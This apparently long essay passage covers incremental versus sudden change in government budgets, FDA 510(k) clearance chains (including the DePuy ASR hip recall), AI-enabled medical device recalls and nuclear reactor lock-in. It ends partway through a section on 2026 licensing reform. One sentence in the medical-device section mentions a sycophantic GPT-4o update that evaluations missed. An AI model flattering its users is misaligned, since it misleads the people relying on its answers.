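Budgets are a good place to look for the facts, because governments draw them up every year, in numbers, for nearly everything they do. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky turned incrementalism into a simple model of the American budget. An agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request, each with some random variation:

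request this year = *b* × last year's budget + random variation

budget this year = *a* × request this year + random variation

If agencies ask for 10 per cent more than their last budget each year and Congress grants 95 per cent of the request, budgets grow by 4.5 per cent a year and double in about 16 years. PoliSciData's *Budgets Explode During Crises, But Follow a Steady Exponential Growth Pattern Otherwise* summarises a study of American government spending from 1791 to 2010, which concluded that this kind of model always produces exponential growth unless a critical juncture interrupts it.

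Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave those interruptions much more weight in their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which they set out in the early 1990s. In their account, a small circle of specialists runs a policy for years and changes it only slightly. Then politicians and the public turn their attention to it, outsiders join in, and the policy changes abruptly.

To see which theory fits, researchers take each category of spending, such as defence or health, and calculate its percentage change from one year to the next, usually adjusted for inflation. They then plot the changes from all categories and years in a single chart. Sixty categories over fifty years would give about 3,000 changes.

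If each change is the sum of many small, independent influences, the chart should be close to a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. About eight of the 3,000 changes would then lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and a change of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 29,000 years of such budgets.

A chart of changes in real budgets has a taller, narrower peak and much fatter tails than a bell curve. This means that more of the changes are tiny, far more are huge, and fewer are moderate. Denmark's budgets for 1985 and 1986 show this pattern in a single year. The median change across government programmes was 1.4 per cent, but energy and environment lost more than 20 per cent, and foreign affairs and justice gained 13 per cent.

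Researchers often measure this shape with L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a bell curve and approaches 1 as a few extreme changes account for more of the variation. It is less sensitive to a single outlier than ordinary kurtosis is, which helps when records are short.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), found the peak and the fat tails in a range of European and North American democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. They also proposed that budget changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of a change of size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵅ. Doubling the size of a change then always divides its frequency by the same factor, whether from 5 to 10 per cent or from 50 to 100.

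The evidence that budget changes have fat tails is stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, re-examined American budget data with 204 changes in total spending. Measured from the smallest change, the largest was about 30 times the size of the median. In 204 draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the largest would typically be about four times the median. But earlier researchers had inferred a power law mainly from charts with logarithmic scales, on which several other fat-tailed curves also look like straight lines. Fatke's formal tests did not rule out a power law, but they did not favour it over a log-normal, a Weibull or even an exponential curve. The tests had little data because only 48 to 69 changes for each type of spending were large enough to count as part of the tail. The choice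 of curve affects estimates of how large the next sudden shift could be, because the curves differ most beyond the largest changes on record.

Pooling can also produce fat tails by itself. Suppose half the categories follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The combined chart will have a tall peak and fat tails, even though every category follows a bell curve. In *The Tortoise or the Hare?*, Breunig and Koski (2012) reduced this problem by measuring the degree of punctuation separately for each budget function in each state. Using spending by all American states between 1984 and 2009, they found that the functions differ a good deal, so a pooled chart does mix steady programmes with volatile ones.

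### How small steps build up to a sudden shift

Jones and Baumgartner explain the pattern by limited attention and institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a decision through an organisation. A government can attend to only a few problems at once. On other problems, officials carry on much as before while circumstances change. Anyone who wants a different policy must get it past committees, votes and vetoes. The mismatch between policy and circumstances grows until it is large enough to overcome this resistance, and the government then corrects it all at once.

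Suppose the spending needed to address a problem rises by 3 units a year while ordinary budgeting adds 1. After seven years the shortfall is 14. If friction prevents any larger change until the shortfall exceeds 15, the government raises spending by 1 in each of the first seven years and by 17 in the eighth. Steady increases of 3 would have reached the same total of 24 with no shortfall along the way.

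Small steps therefore keep up only if officials can adjust policy at least as fast as the problem changes. Otherwise the error grows each year by the difference, however wisely they choose each step. A rule that limits the size of each step has the same weakness if it makes steps slow to approve. Taking small steps frequently, as Lindblom advised, would avoid this, but only if the people who must approve them can work at that pace.

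Fat tails alone do not establish that friction is responsible. Wars and financial crises arrive suddenly, so even a government that responded perfectly to events would make some sudden changes. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) therefore compared institutions within the same country, because these all face the same events. If friction matters, the distribution of changes should have fatter tails where decisions are harder to make. They found this pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, where changes became more uneven as the process moved from raising an issue to spending money on it.

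American checks and balances cannot fully explain why public budgets change through both small steps and sudden shifts. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010), in *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, found similar proportions of small, medium and large changes in Danish and American spending over many decades, despite the two countries' clearly different institutions. Limited attention is a plausible explanation for the similarity, since politicians in both countries have only so much time.

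In all these systems, large changes are difficult but not forbidden. A strict stay-close rule might make the pattern worse. People could make a large change only by setting the rule aside, and they would probably do so in an emergency, when pressure for drastic action is greatest. Governments faced such pressure when they shut reactors after the Fukushima accident. People would then have to choose among untried arrangements with little time to assess them and little evidence, because the rule had prevented trials.

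Budget figures show how large a change was but not how long anyone considered it, so they cannot confirm that large changes are hasty. Research on Texas schools gives that idea some indirect support. Carla Flink followed hundreds of schools from 1993 to 2010 and found that small budget changes became less likely as test results slipped, according to American University, where she worked. Large changes therefore tended to come when results were already getting worse.

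In *Do governments maintain major policy changes?*, Flink and Robinson used the same kind of data to study what followed large changes in spending. A large increase in spending on teaching per pupil was very likely to lead to a decrease the following year, and districts quickly reversed drastic cuts, but both kinds of reversal were only partial. Districts might have changed course because they had acted in haste, or because they had received a one-off grant or postponed a payment for a year.

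### Whether large budget changes improve results

The shape of the distribution shows how policy changes but doesn't show whether it improves. Judging improvement requires a separate measure of results, which few researchers have.

Chen and Flink (2022), in *Budgetary changes and organizational performance*, compared changes in highway maintenance spending in the 50 American states between 1995 and 2013 with changes in a fairly clear measure of results, the share of roads in acceptable condition. Spending changed far more erratically than road conditions did. State agencies softened the effect of large cuts but did not seem to turn large increases into better roads.

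American federal agencies showed a similar asymmetry between 2004 and 2014. Agencies whose budgets grew went on to meet a smaller share of their own targets, while cuts had no measurable effect. A growing agency may be taking on harder work, and new staff need time to learn their jobs, so the fall may be a poor guide to the effect of the extra money over a decade. Agencies also set their own targets, and may choose more ambitious ones when they have more to spend.

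Breunig and Koski found that the more punctuated a state's budget function was, the less it grew over the long run. This gives some support to Lindblom's claim that frequent small steps can cover more ground than occasional large ones, although a bigger budget is not necessarily a better one. Some of the effect may also be arithmetic. A budget that alternately rises by 30 per cent and falls by 20 per cent has an average annual change of 5 per cent but grows by only about 2 per cent a year, while one that rises by 5 per cent every year grows by the full 5 per cent.

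None of these studies found that large changes brought better results, but they are limited evidence about bold redesign. If large changes tend to follow failure, as Flink's work suggests, a simple comparison will make them look worse than they are. A large change in spending also may not involve a new design. An agency that spends 40 per cent more on resurfacing roads by familiar methods is doing more of something engineers already understand. A better design, if there is one, may require a different way of maintaining roads, which an agency could try on a small budget.

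### Overreactions that last

A government that has waited too long to act may then overreact. In *Policy bubbles*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2014) described policy overreactions as policies that impose costs on society without matching benefits. He called an overreaction a "policy bubble" when positive feedback sustains it over a relatively long time. Policymakers and the public may be overconfident about a policy, or they may copy one another and come to share the same enthusiasm or alarm. Each round of support then makes the next more likely. Maor's later article, *Towards a theory of policy bubbles*, describes the result as prolonged overinvestment, with causes ranging from an individual's emotions and friendships to the design of institutions.

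Policy bubbles are much easier to suspect than to prove. A collapse in house prices can show that buyers paid too much, but most public policies have no market price. Maor's examples of suspected bubbles include the euro area, privatisation and nuclear deterrence, all of which have informed defenders. A critic who calls one of them an overreaction must show what it achieved and what a smaller response would have achieved.

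*Policy Bubbles* (Jones, Thomas and Wolfe, 2014) examines three likely bubbles: school reform, the contracting-out of public services, and crime policy in the United States. The figures for crime policy are unusually good. According to *The Role of Policy in Prison Growth and Decline* (Neal and Rick, 2023), the share of Americans in prison or jail rose by roughly 400 per cent between 1975 and 2008. Neal and Rick caution that crime, arrests, convictions and time served all affect the total, and that the available data are not good enough to separate their effects precisely.

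Whether this was an overreaction also depends on what the extra imprisonment achieved. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He obtained or reconstructed the data for eight, found significant problems of method in seven, and came to interpret four substantially differently. His best estimate was that reducing imprisonment somewhat from its level at the time would have had no net effect on crime. That suggests the last part of the expansion imprisoned more people without reducing crime overall. It does not show the same for the first part, because imprisonment may prevent more crime when courts use it only for the most dangerous offenders.

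Each year's policy stayed close to the last, but the American imprisonment rate still rose by 400 per cent over 33 years, an average of about 5 per cent a year. Annual changes of that size would not stand out in a chart of budget changes. By Lindblom's account, someone should have noticed the error and corrected it along the way. But the people who were harmed most were poorly placed to act as watchdogs, since nearly every American state bars people serving sentences for serious crimes from voting.

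## Medical devices approved for resembling older ones

Small changes can also add up unnoticed in engineering, even when a regulator reviews each one. Since 1976, a stay-close rule in American law has let manufacturers sell many medical devices without a clinical trial if they show that each new device closely resembles one already on the market. Aviation regulators similarly certify some aircraft as changes to older types. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the device rule to tens of thousands of devices, so researchers have a long record of the results.

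### What a manufacturer has to show

Until 1976, the FDA generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. Congress changed this with the Medical Device Amendments, which the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes in detail. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III.

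The maker of a Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical data that give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The maker of a Class II device usually needs only 510(k) clearance. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale.

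Under the definition Congress adopted in 1990, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technological characteristics must also be the same or, if they differ, must leave it as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may ask for clinical data, but manufacturers frequently rely on laboratory tests and descriptions, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021).

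The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes a House committee's explanation in 1976 that the term "substantially equivalent" was "not intended to be so narrow" as to cover only identical devices. The committee also did not want the term to cover every device with the same purpose, and it wanted the FDA to read the term narrowly where safety and effectiveness required. The Institute of Medicine found that, in practice, nearly all devices with new technological characteristics pass as substantially equivalent.

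The 1990 law also let manufacturers use devices introduced after 1976 as predicates, so a device could qualify by resembling one that had itself qualified by resembling something older. Many of these chains of predicates begin with a device from before 1976. Expert panels had sorted those early devices into classes by type, but neither the panels nor the FDA had assessed the safety of individual products. Clearance therefore means only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, and often nobody has formally established how safe the predicate is.

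### The DePuy ASR hip

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fits an artificial socket, called a cup, and a ball on a stem fixed in the thigh bone. Many designs line the cup with plastic, but in DePuy Orthopaedics' ASR, a metal ball moved directly against a one-piece metal cup.

The FDA received DePuy's first American application for the hip in March 2004 and cleared it in August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) names three predicates: the metal-on-metal version of DePuy's Pinnacle cup, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and a set of DePuy sleeves that join the ball to the stem. The company argued that the ASR resembled them in design, materials and intended use.

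In 2008 DePuy applied to sell larger cup sizes. Its application, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed as *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, names seven predicates, including the original ASR. DePuy described the change as simply adding sizes and wrote that it raised no new safety or effectiveness issues. The FDA cleared the larger sizes in 86 days. DePuy's summaries for the two applications contain no clinical results.

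Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, so Congress intended them to go through premarket approval. The law let some Class III devices use the easier 510(k) route temporarily, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 types of Class III device could still use the 510(k) route in December 2012.

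Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR's predicates, their predicates and so on, back more than five decades. They found 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 heads and sleeves. They also note that a device can remain a valid predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

National registries, which record how long implants last, provided the evidence that was missing when surgeons began using the hip. In September 2008, two months after the second clearance, the Australian registry reported that surgeons were replacing the ASR at a high rate. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13 per cent of ASR patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in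 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then surgeons had implanted more than 93,000.

Ardaugh and colleagues give July 2008 as the date of clearance, but the worst problems were probably in the sizes that the FDA had cleared in 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics said in its recall statement that the risk was highest among women and in hips with heads smaller than 50 millimetres. The 2005 clearance covered heads of 39 to 55 millimetres, and the 2008 clearance covered heads of 57 to 63.

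A related version, which DePuy sold only outside the United States, resurfaced the joint instead of replacing all of it. The National Joint Registry's *Outcomes after joint replacement 2003 to 2015* puts its ten-year failure rate at 27 per cent. The rate was about 3 per cent for a widely used hip that combined a Pinnacle cup with a plastic bearing surface. Surgeons often chose the large metal designs for younger patients, so the two groups are not fully comparable, but a much better option was already on sale.

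### How small differences add up

A developer who makes only small changes may get stuck with a design that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists. When each new medical device is approved for resembling an earlier one, called its predicate, there is a different danger. Over a chain of such approvals, a manufacturer's devices can get worse without the manufacturer noticing.

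SafeOpt avoids this because it tests designs as it goes, and so measures the safety margin afresh before it applies *L*, the limit on how fast that margin can change. If nobody measures the margins along a chain, the possible losses accumulate. Suppose the last device with good clinical evidence has a margin of at least *m*, and the *n* devices after it differ from their predecessors by distances *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The margin that anyone can guarantee for the newest device is

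*m* − *L*(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

A reviewer who compares the newest device only with its immediate predecessor, and assumes that the predecessor is as good as the tested device, subtracts only *L* times *d*ₙ.

Suppose a hip implant has a five-year failure rate of 3 per cent and each new model fails 10 per cent more often than the last. The second model's rate is 3.3 per cent. A trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, so no manufacturer would run one. After 15 such changes, the failure rate is about 12.5 per cent, close to the ASR's.

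The ASR may not have gone wrong this gradually. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry but did not measure its predecessors' failure rates, and the 95 devices form a branching tree rather than a single line. One change may have caused most of the harm. Large metal-on-metal hips from several other product lines also failed unusually often, which suggests that resemblance to existing designs was part of the problem. Either way, a large and long enough clinical study could have revealed the fault.

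A chain of predicates can also grow before evidence about the earlier devices is available. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. The newest predicate cited for each device was 3.6 years old on average, but a fault in a hip implant may take five years or more to show up clearly. DePuy used the ASR as a predicate less than three years after the device was first cleared, and two years before the British five-year figures appeared.

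Surgical meshes, which support weak tissue, have similar chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines the public evidence for 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976. The FDA's database had no summary for six others, and the summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details or clinical data.

### Recalls along the chain

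Two studies published together in 2023 tested whether devices with troubled predicates are more likely to fail, using recalls as the measure of failure. A recall can be a correction or a withdrawal. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order to device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious and indicate a high probability of serious harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices whose manufacturers had cited a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices descended from matched predicates without one (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

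Everhart and colleagues studied all cleared devices, not just those with serious recalls, and found the problem much less common. About 94 per cent had no predicate with a recall in progress at the time. Less than 1 per cent had three or more such predicates, and these devices were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices with none. The average probability of recall was 11.4 per cent. Devices with more predicates also had more recalls. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer, as one would expect if extra years on the market help to expose faults.

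These figures do not prove that devices inherit faults from their predicates. Some kinds of device are more dangerous or attract closer attention, and a device and its predicate are usually of the same kind, so both may be recalled for that reason. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. Still, the law allows a manufacturer to choose a predicate that has had a serious recall, and that choice gives the FDA a reason to examine the new device more closely.

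### Recall rates under the two routes

Dubin and colleagues found more recalls after premarket approval than after 510(k) clearance, though one might expect fewer if clinical trials make devices safer. They followed every device that entered the market through either route between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
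| Share with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The study found that, after allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate and 7.3 times the Class I recall rate.

Most of this difference could come from selection. The FDA sends the riskiest devices to the stricter route, and a faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a faulty wheelchair. The agency also requires more monitoring of approved devices, which uncovers more faults. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through different routes. In orthopaedics, manufacturers recalled 578 of 5,375 cleared devices and one of 24 approved devices. At the rate for cleared devices, two or three of the 24 would have been recalled, so the difference could easily be chance.

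Earlier researchers had found that 510(k) devices were between 2 and 12 times as likely to have a recall as devices with premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues think some of those researchers counted every approved modification, called a supplement, as a separate device, which made recalls after premarket approval look rarer. Different studies have found medians from 6.5 to 50 supplements per approved device, and the evidence for supplements is often weak or includes no clinical data. Small differences can therefore add up under the stricter premarket route too, although the original device did have a clinical trial.

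Those trials may also be weak. Dubin and colleagues cite a review of heart and blood-vessel devices in which only 27 per cent of the studies supporting approval were randomised. Redberg, who helped trace the ASR's ancestry, argued in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that high-risk devices should have premarket approval and randomised trials.

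### The argument over replacing the route

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. The Institute's committee concluded in 2011 that the route could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as a device could qualify by resembling any previously cleared one. It advised against spending more money to improve the route and recommended that Congress replace it with a system that assessed devices before and after they went on sale.

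The committee did not want to replace the system immediately. It thought nobody yet had enough information to design a replacement, and asked the FDA to gather that information first. It also saw no public-health crisis, and accepted that long use in clinics gives some confidence in older devices.

Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency should keep the route and was already improving it, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The industry's trade association also rejected the committee's report. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), written by a lawyer, defended the route as right for most devices. The route was still the main way devices reached the American market in 2026.

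The practical case for the 510(k) route is strong. In the years Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year and gave premarket approval to 31. Sending every device through the stricter route would have multiplied the premarket approval workload by about 90. Many devices also have too few users for a large trial. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study by Everhart and colleagues, told Medical Xpress (*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, 2023) that the route "energizes innovation and competition", though she wanted more guidance for devices with risky characteristics.

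Defenders can also point out that serious recalls are rare. Dubin and colleagues put the probability of a Class I recall within nine years of clearance at 0.9 per cent. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found only 11 such recalls among 3,194 devices, or 0.3 per cent. But counting only Class I recalls leaves out some serious failures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) attributes an ASR recall to the device's design but rates it only Class II.

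A stricter rule would have prevented some harm and delayed some useful devices. Recall databases record some of the harm, but not the patients who would have gone without treatment while a company ran a trial. The Institute of Medicine concluded that nobody had the information to tell whether this approval route helped or hindered innovation. The route's survival is poor evidence of lock-in because no one has shown that a replacement's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

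### New designs without a predicate

The law puts a new device in Class III by default if it has no suitable predicate. A manufacturer with an unfamiliar design may therefore have to meet the same requirements as for a pacemaker, even if its device is no more dangerous than a wheelchair. A design that is safer because it works differently may be harder to bring to market than a copy of a mediocre one, since the difference can raise new safety questions and the copy only has to match its predicate. According to the National Academies, the law also gives the FDA no framework for considering whether a 510(k) device is innovative.

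The De Novo route reduces this problem. It is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The manufacturer provides evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and the FDA can then place it in Class I or II. After that, any company may use the device as a predicate for similar ones. The new chain of predicates therefore starts from a device that the FDA has assessed for safety and effectiveness.

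But the first company bears most of the cost, and its rivals can then use the cheaper 510(k) route. Some companies may therefore prefer to make a new design look more like an old one, or to wait for someone else to go first. Nobody knows how often this keeps safer devices off the market.

### AI-enabled devices and changes agreed in advance

Most medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans, also reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a 2025 study of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

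About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation, and suggests that the 510(k) process may miss early failures. It proposes tests on new patients before clearance, or temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The early timing is partly a result of how new the devices are, since there has been less time for later recalls to occur. The study also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some faults.

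Developers often want to retrain AI software as they collect more data. Ordinarily, a significant change to a cleared device needs another 510(k) application. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effects they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes go through the usual process.

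Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects nearly as many strokes in a fixed set of test cases. Using the software to look for tumours would require a new application.

A plan like this can prevent the drift that chains of predicates allow if it compares every update with the version that the FDA cleared. If each update's stroke detection rate may be 1 percentage point lower than the previous one's, ten updates could lower the rate by 10 points. If no update may fall more than 2 points below the original version, the total loss stays within 2 points however many updates the company makes. The 2022 law adds a similar safeguard between products by letting other manufacturers use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one later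 changed under a plan.

The tests still have to measure the right things. A limit on missed strokes would not stop an update that doubled false alarms, just as OpenAI's evaluations did not stop its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

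## Reactors and airliners built close to proven designs

A faulty hip implant harms one patient at a time, so the fault can show up in registry data after a few thousand operations. A single plane crash or reactor accident can harm hundreds of people or more, so regulators want strong evidence before anyone uses a new design. Most of their evidence comes from existing designs, which gives manufacturers a reason to stay close to them. Airliners built this way became very safe. Critics of the nuclear industry argue that the same caution kept it using an inferior reactor design.

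### How light water came to dominate

Light-water reactors cool their fuel with ordinary water. Other power reactors use coolants such as heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) used the industry's history to illustrate the theory that an inferior technology can take over a market if each sale makes it more attractive to the next buyer. He wrote that light water was considered inferior but dominated anyway, largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily.

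Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and pressurised water suited that. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the fastest way was for Rickover's team to adapt its aircraft-carrier reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after work began.

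Public money paid for most of Shippingport, and American loans and fuel guarantees later helped sell light-water reactors in Europe. Manufacturers also subsidised the design. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 complete plants at fixed prices in the 1960s, and the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the companies lost heavily on them overall. The low prices led utilities to underestimate what later plants would cost.

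Cowan's mechanism also depends on learning by doing. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles, and light water starts at 100 and a rival at 90. The 16th light-water plant then costs about 66. A utility that wants a single plant will choose it over the rival's first at 90. The rival's 16th plant would cost only 59, but nobody has a reason to pay for the 15 before it.

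In practice, American reactors became much more expensive to build during the 1970s, so experience can't have given light-water reactors their lead simply by making them cheaper. Trained staff, established suppliers and familiar licensing requirements probably mattered more. Reactors with other coolants also had some chance to succeed. Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, but Dungeness B, the first advanced gas-cooled reactor to begin construction, was started in 1965 and supplied no power until 1983. Canada developed heavy-water reactors that still run today.

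Liebowitz and Margolis count an inferior outcome as an avoidable error only if people knew enough to choose better. Utilities ordered most of the existing American plants before anyone had actual construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial ones, according to the Department of Energy study. They could not have known which design was best, but they could have recognized that and ordered fewer plants until the first results came in.

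### Whether light water shut out safer reactors

The essay *Technology lock-in accidents* makes the strongest claim about safety. It argues that American engineers had a much safer design in the 1950s, the molten-salt reactor, and that an industry and a regulator committed to light-water reactors shut it out. A molten-salt reactor runs at atmospheric pressure and has no water in its core, so it cannot have the steam explosion that light-water engineers spend so much money guarding against. The essay calls the problems of a molten-salt cooling system "readily solved".

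The design's record is less reassuring. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969. It produced about 8 megawatts of heat, compared with around 3,000 for a large commercial reactor. Engineers later found cracks in the metal exposed to the salt. In 1994 they discovered that uranium had escaped from the stored salt as a gas and collected elsewhere in the plant, which led to a long and difficult clean-up. The experiment showed that a molten-salt reactor can run, but it was too small and brief to show how often such reactors would fail across a fleet.

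Sodium-cooled reactors have a longer but mixed record. In 1986, engineers at an American test reactor, EBR-II, cut off its coolant pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor expanded as it heated up, which slowed the chain reaction and reduced its power before any damage occurred. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium leak caused a fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995, and the plant ran for only about 250 days before the government abandoned it. Fermi 1, another sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, partly melted down in 1966.

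Gas-cooled reactors with heat-resistant fuel now have the best demonstration at commercial scale. In 2023 Chinese engineers cut off the cooling to two reactors at a plant in Shandong, each producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down without emergency systems. An earlier American plant, Fort St. Vrain, was out of action for most of its ten years, partly because water leaked into it.

A new coolant often replaces one hazard with another. Boydon, Hewish and Riekert, in *The problems with innovation in the nuclear industry*, note that a reactor without water avoids hydrogen explosions but may suffer sodium fires or faster cracking of its metal parts. Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the two worst accidents in light-water plants, are evidence against that design only if another would have done better over a similar number of years in operation, and no other design has run for nearly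 as long.

Engineers also improved safety while keeping the light-water reactor. Passive designs use gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps to cool the reactor. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a large tank of water above the reactor and can cool itself for 72 hours without outside power or action by its operators. American regulators approved the design in 2006. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, considered such reactors safer than those that had suffered major accidents, but most of the sixty or more reactors then under construction were improved versions of older designs.

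Buyers were often more conservative than regulators. The *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* reports that American utility executives "rejected all options for radical departures from proven technology" and asked for safer, simpler light-water reactors instead. Cost held back even those designs, which include the AP1000. The first two AP1000s to run in the United States came about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Lock-in is therefore a reasonably strong explanation for why light water dominates, but the case that it kept a proven, safer reactor off the market is much weaker.

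### Why licensing evidence favours old designs

A company with an unfamiliar reactor faces what Boydon and colleagues call a Catch-22. Boydon is a former head of licensing at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). They describe a regulator who told the developer of a small reactor that it had no relevant operating experience, test data or evidence of good practice. The criticism was correct, but the developer needed that evidence to operate a reactor and could get it only by operating one.

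They suggest that engineers commission a plant in stages, with extra instruments and stops for assessment, much as test pilots begin with short, simple flights. Engineers can also design a reactor to tolerate the failures they are unsure about. If its core can survive extreme temperatures, for instance, a mistake in predicting those temperatures matters less. Neither method deals fully with ageing, because a metal part may behave perfectly during commissioning and crack ten years later. A prototype could provide years of operating data, but it needs a licence too, and few companies can afford to build a reactor only for its data.

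Boydon and colleagues also explain why a nuclear regulator has less reason than a surgeon to risk something untested. The first heart-transplant patient would presumably have died without the operation. Existing reactors do not pose an unacceptable risk, so a new design has less room to improve safety, and the danger of trying it is harder to justify.

### Safety devices that get in each other's way

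Regulators who keep a familiar design can still try to make it safer by adding to it. Nichols and Wildavsky (1987) argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that such additions, a kind of incremental engineering, sometimes make a plant more dangerous. Wildavsky had previously helped to write the early model of incremental budgets.

Their best example is the snubber, a device that steadies a pipe during an earthquake. Snubbers can fail, they block access for inspection, and they make the pipework more rigid. A rigid pipe is under more stress when it heats up and cools down, which happens every time operators start or stop the reactor, but a serious earthquake may never happen. An inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000".

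Four devices make six pairs that could interfere with each other, but 4,000 make about eight million. Most of those pairs will never interact. An engineer still has to find the ones that might, and assessing each new device by itself will not reveal them.

Other precautions had similar drawbacks. Filling a reactor's containment building with nitrogen stops hydrogen from burning, but workers then need breathing equipment to enter, so they inspect the building less often. Frequent tests of emergency diesel generators can wear them out. The detailed requirements also overwhelmed the inspectors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew staff away from routine work, NRC officials told Congress they had completed only about 30 per cent of required inspections.

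Nichols and Wildavsky relied on interviews and individual cases, and did not count how often added devices had prevented accidents. Nitrogen proved useful at Fukushima in 2011, where hydrogen exploded in the outer reactor buildings but not inside the nitrogen-filled containments. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted fewer detailed specifications and more attention to how the whole plant performed, though they did not want regulators to stop adding devices altogether.

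British practitioners still describe much the same problem. In 2026, at a meeting reported in the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, people from several dangerous industries complained that requirements pile up and no one removes the old ones. Offshore safety cases, the documents that argue an installation is safe, are now 400 to 800 pages long, and few of the workers they protect will read one.

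### American and British reform in 2026

Both countries are now trying to make room for new designs. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to license reactors faster. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports the agency's 553-page proposal to rewrite its licensing rules.

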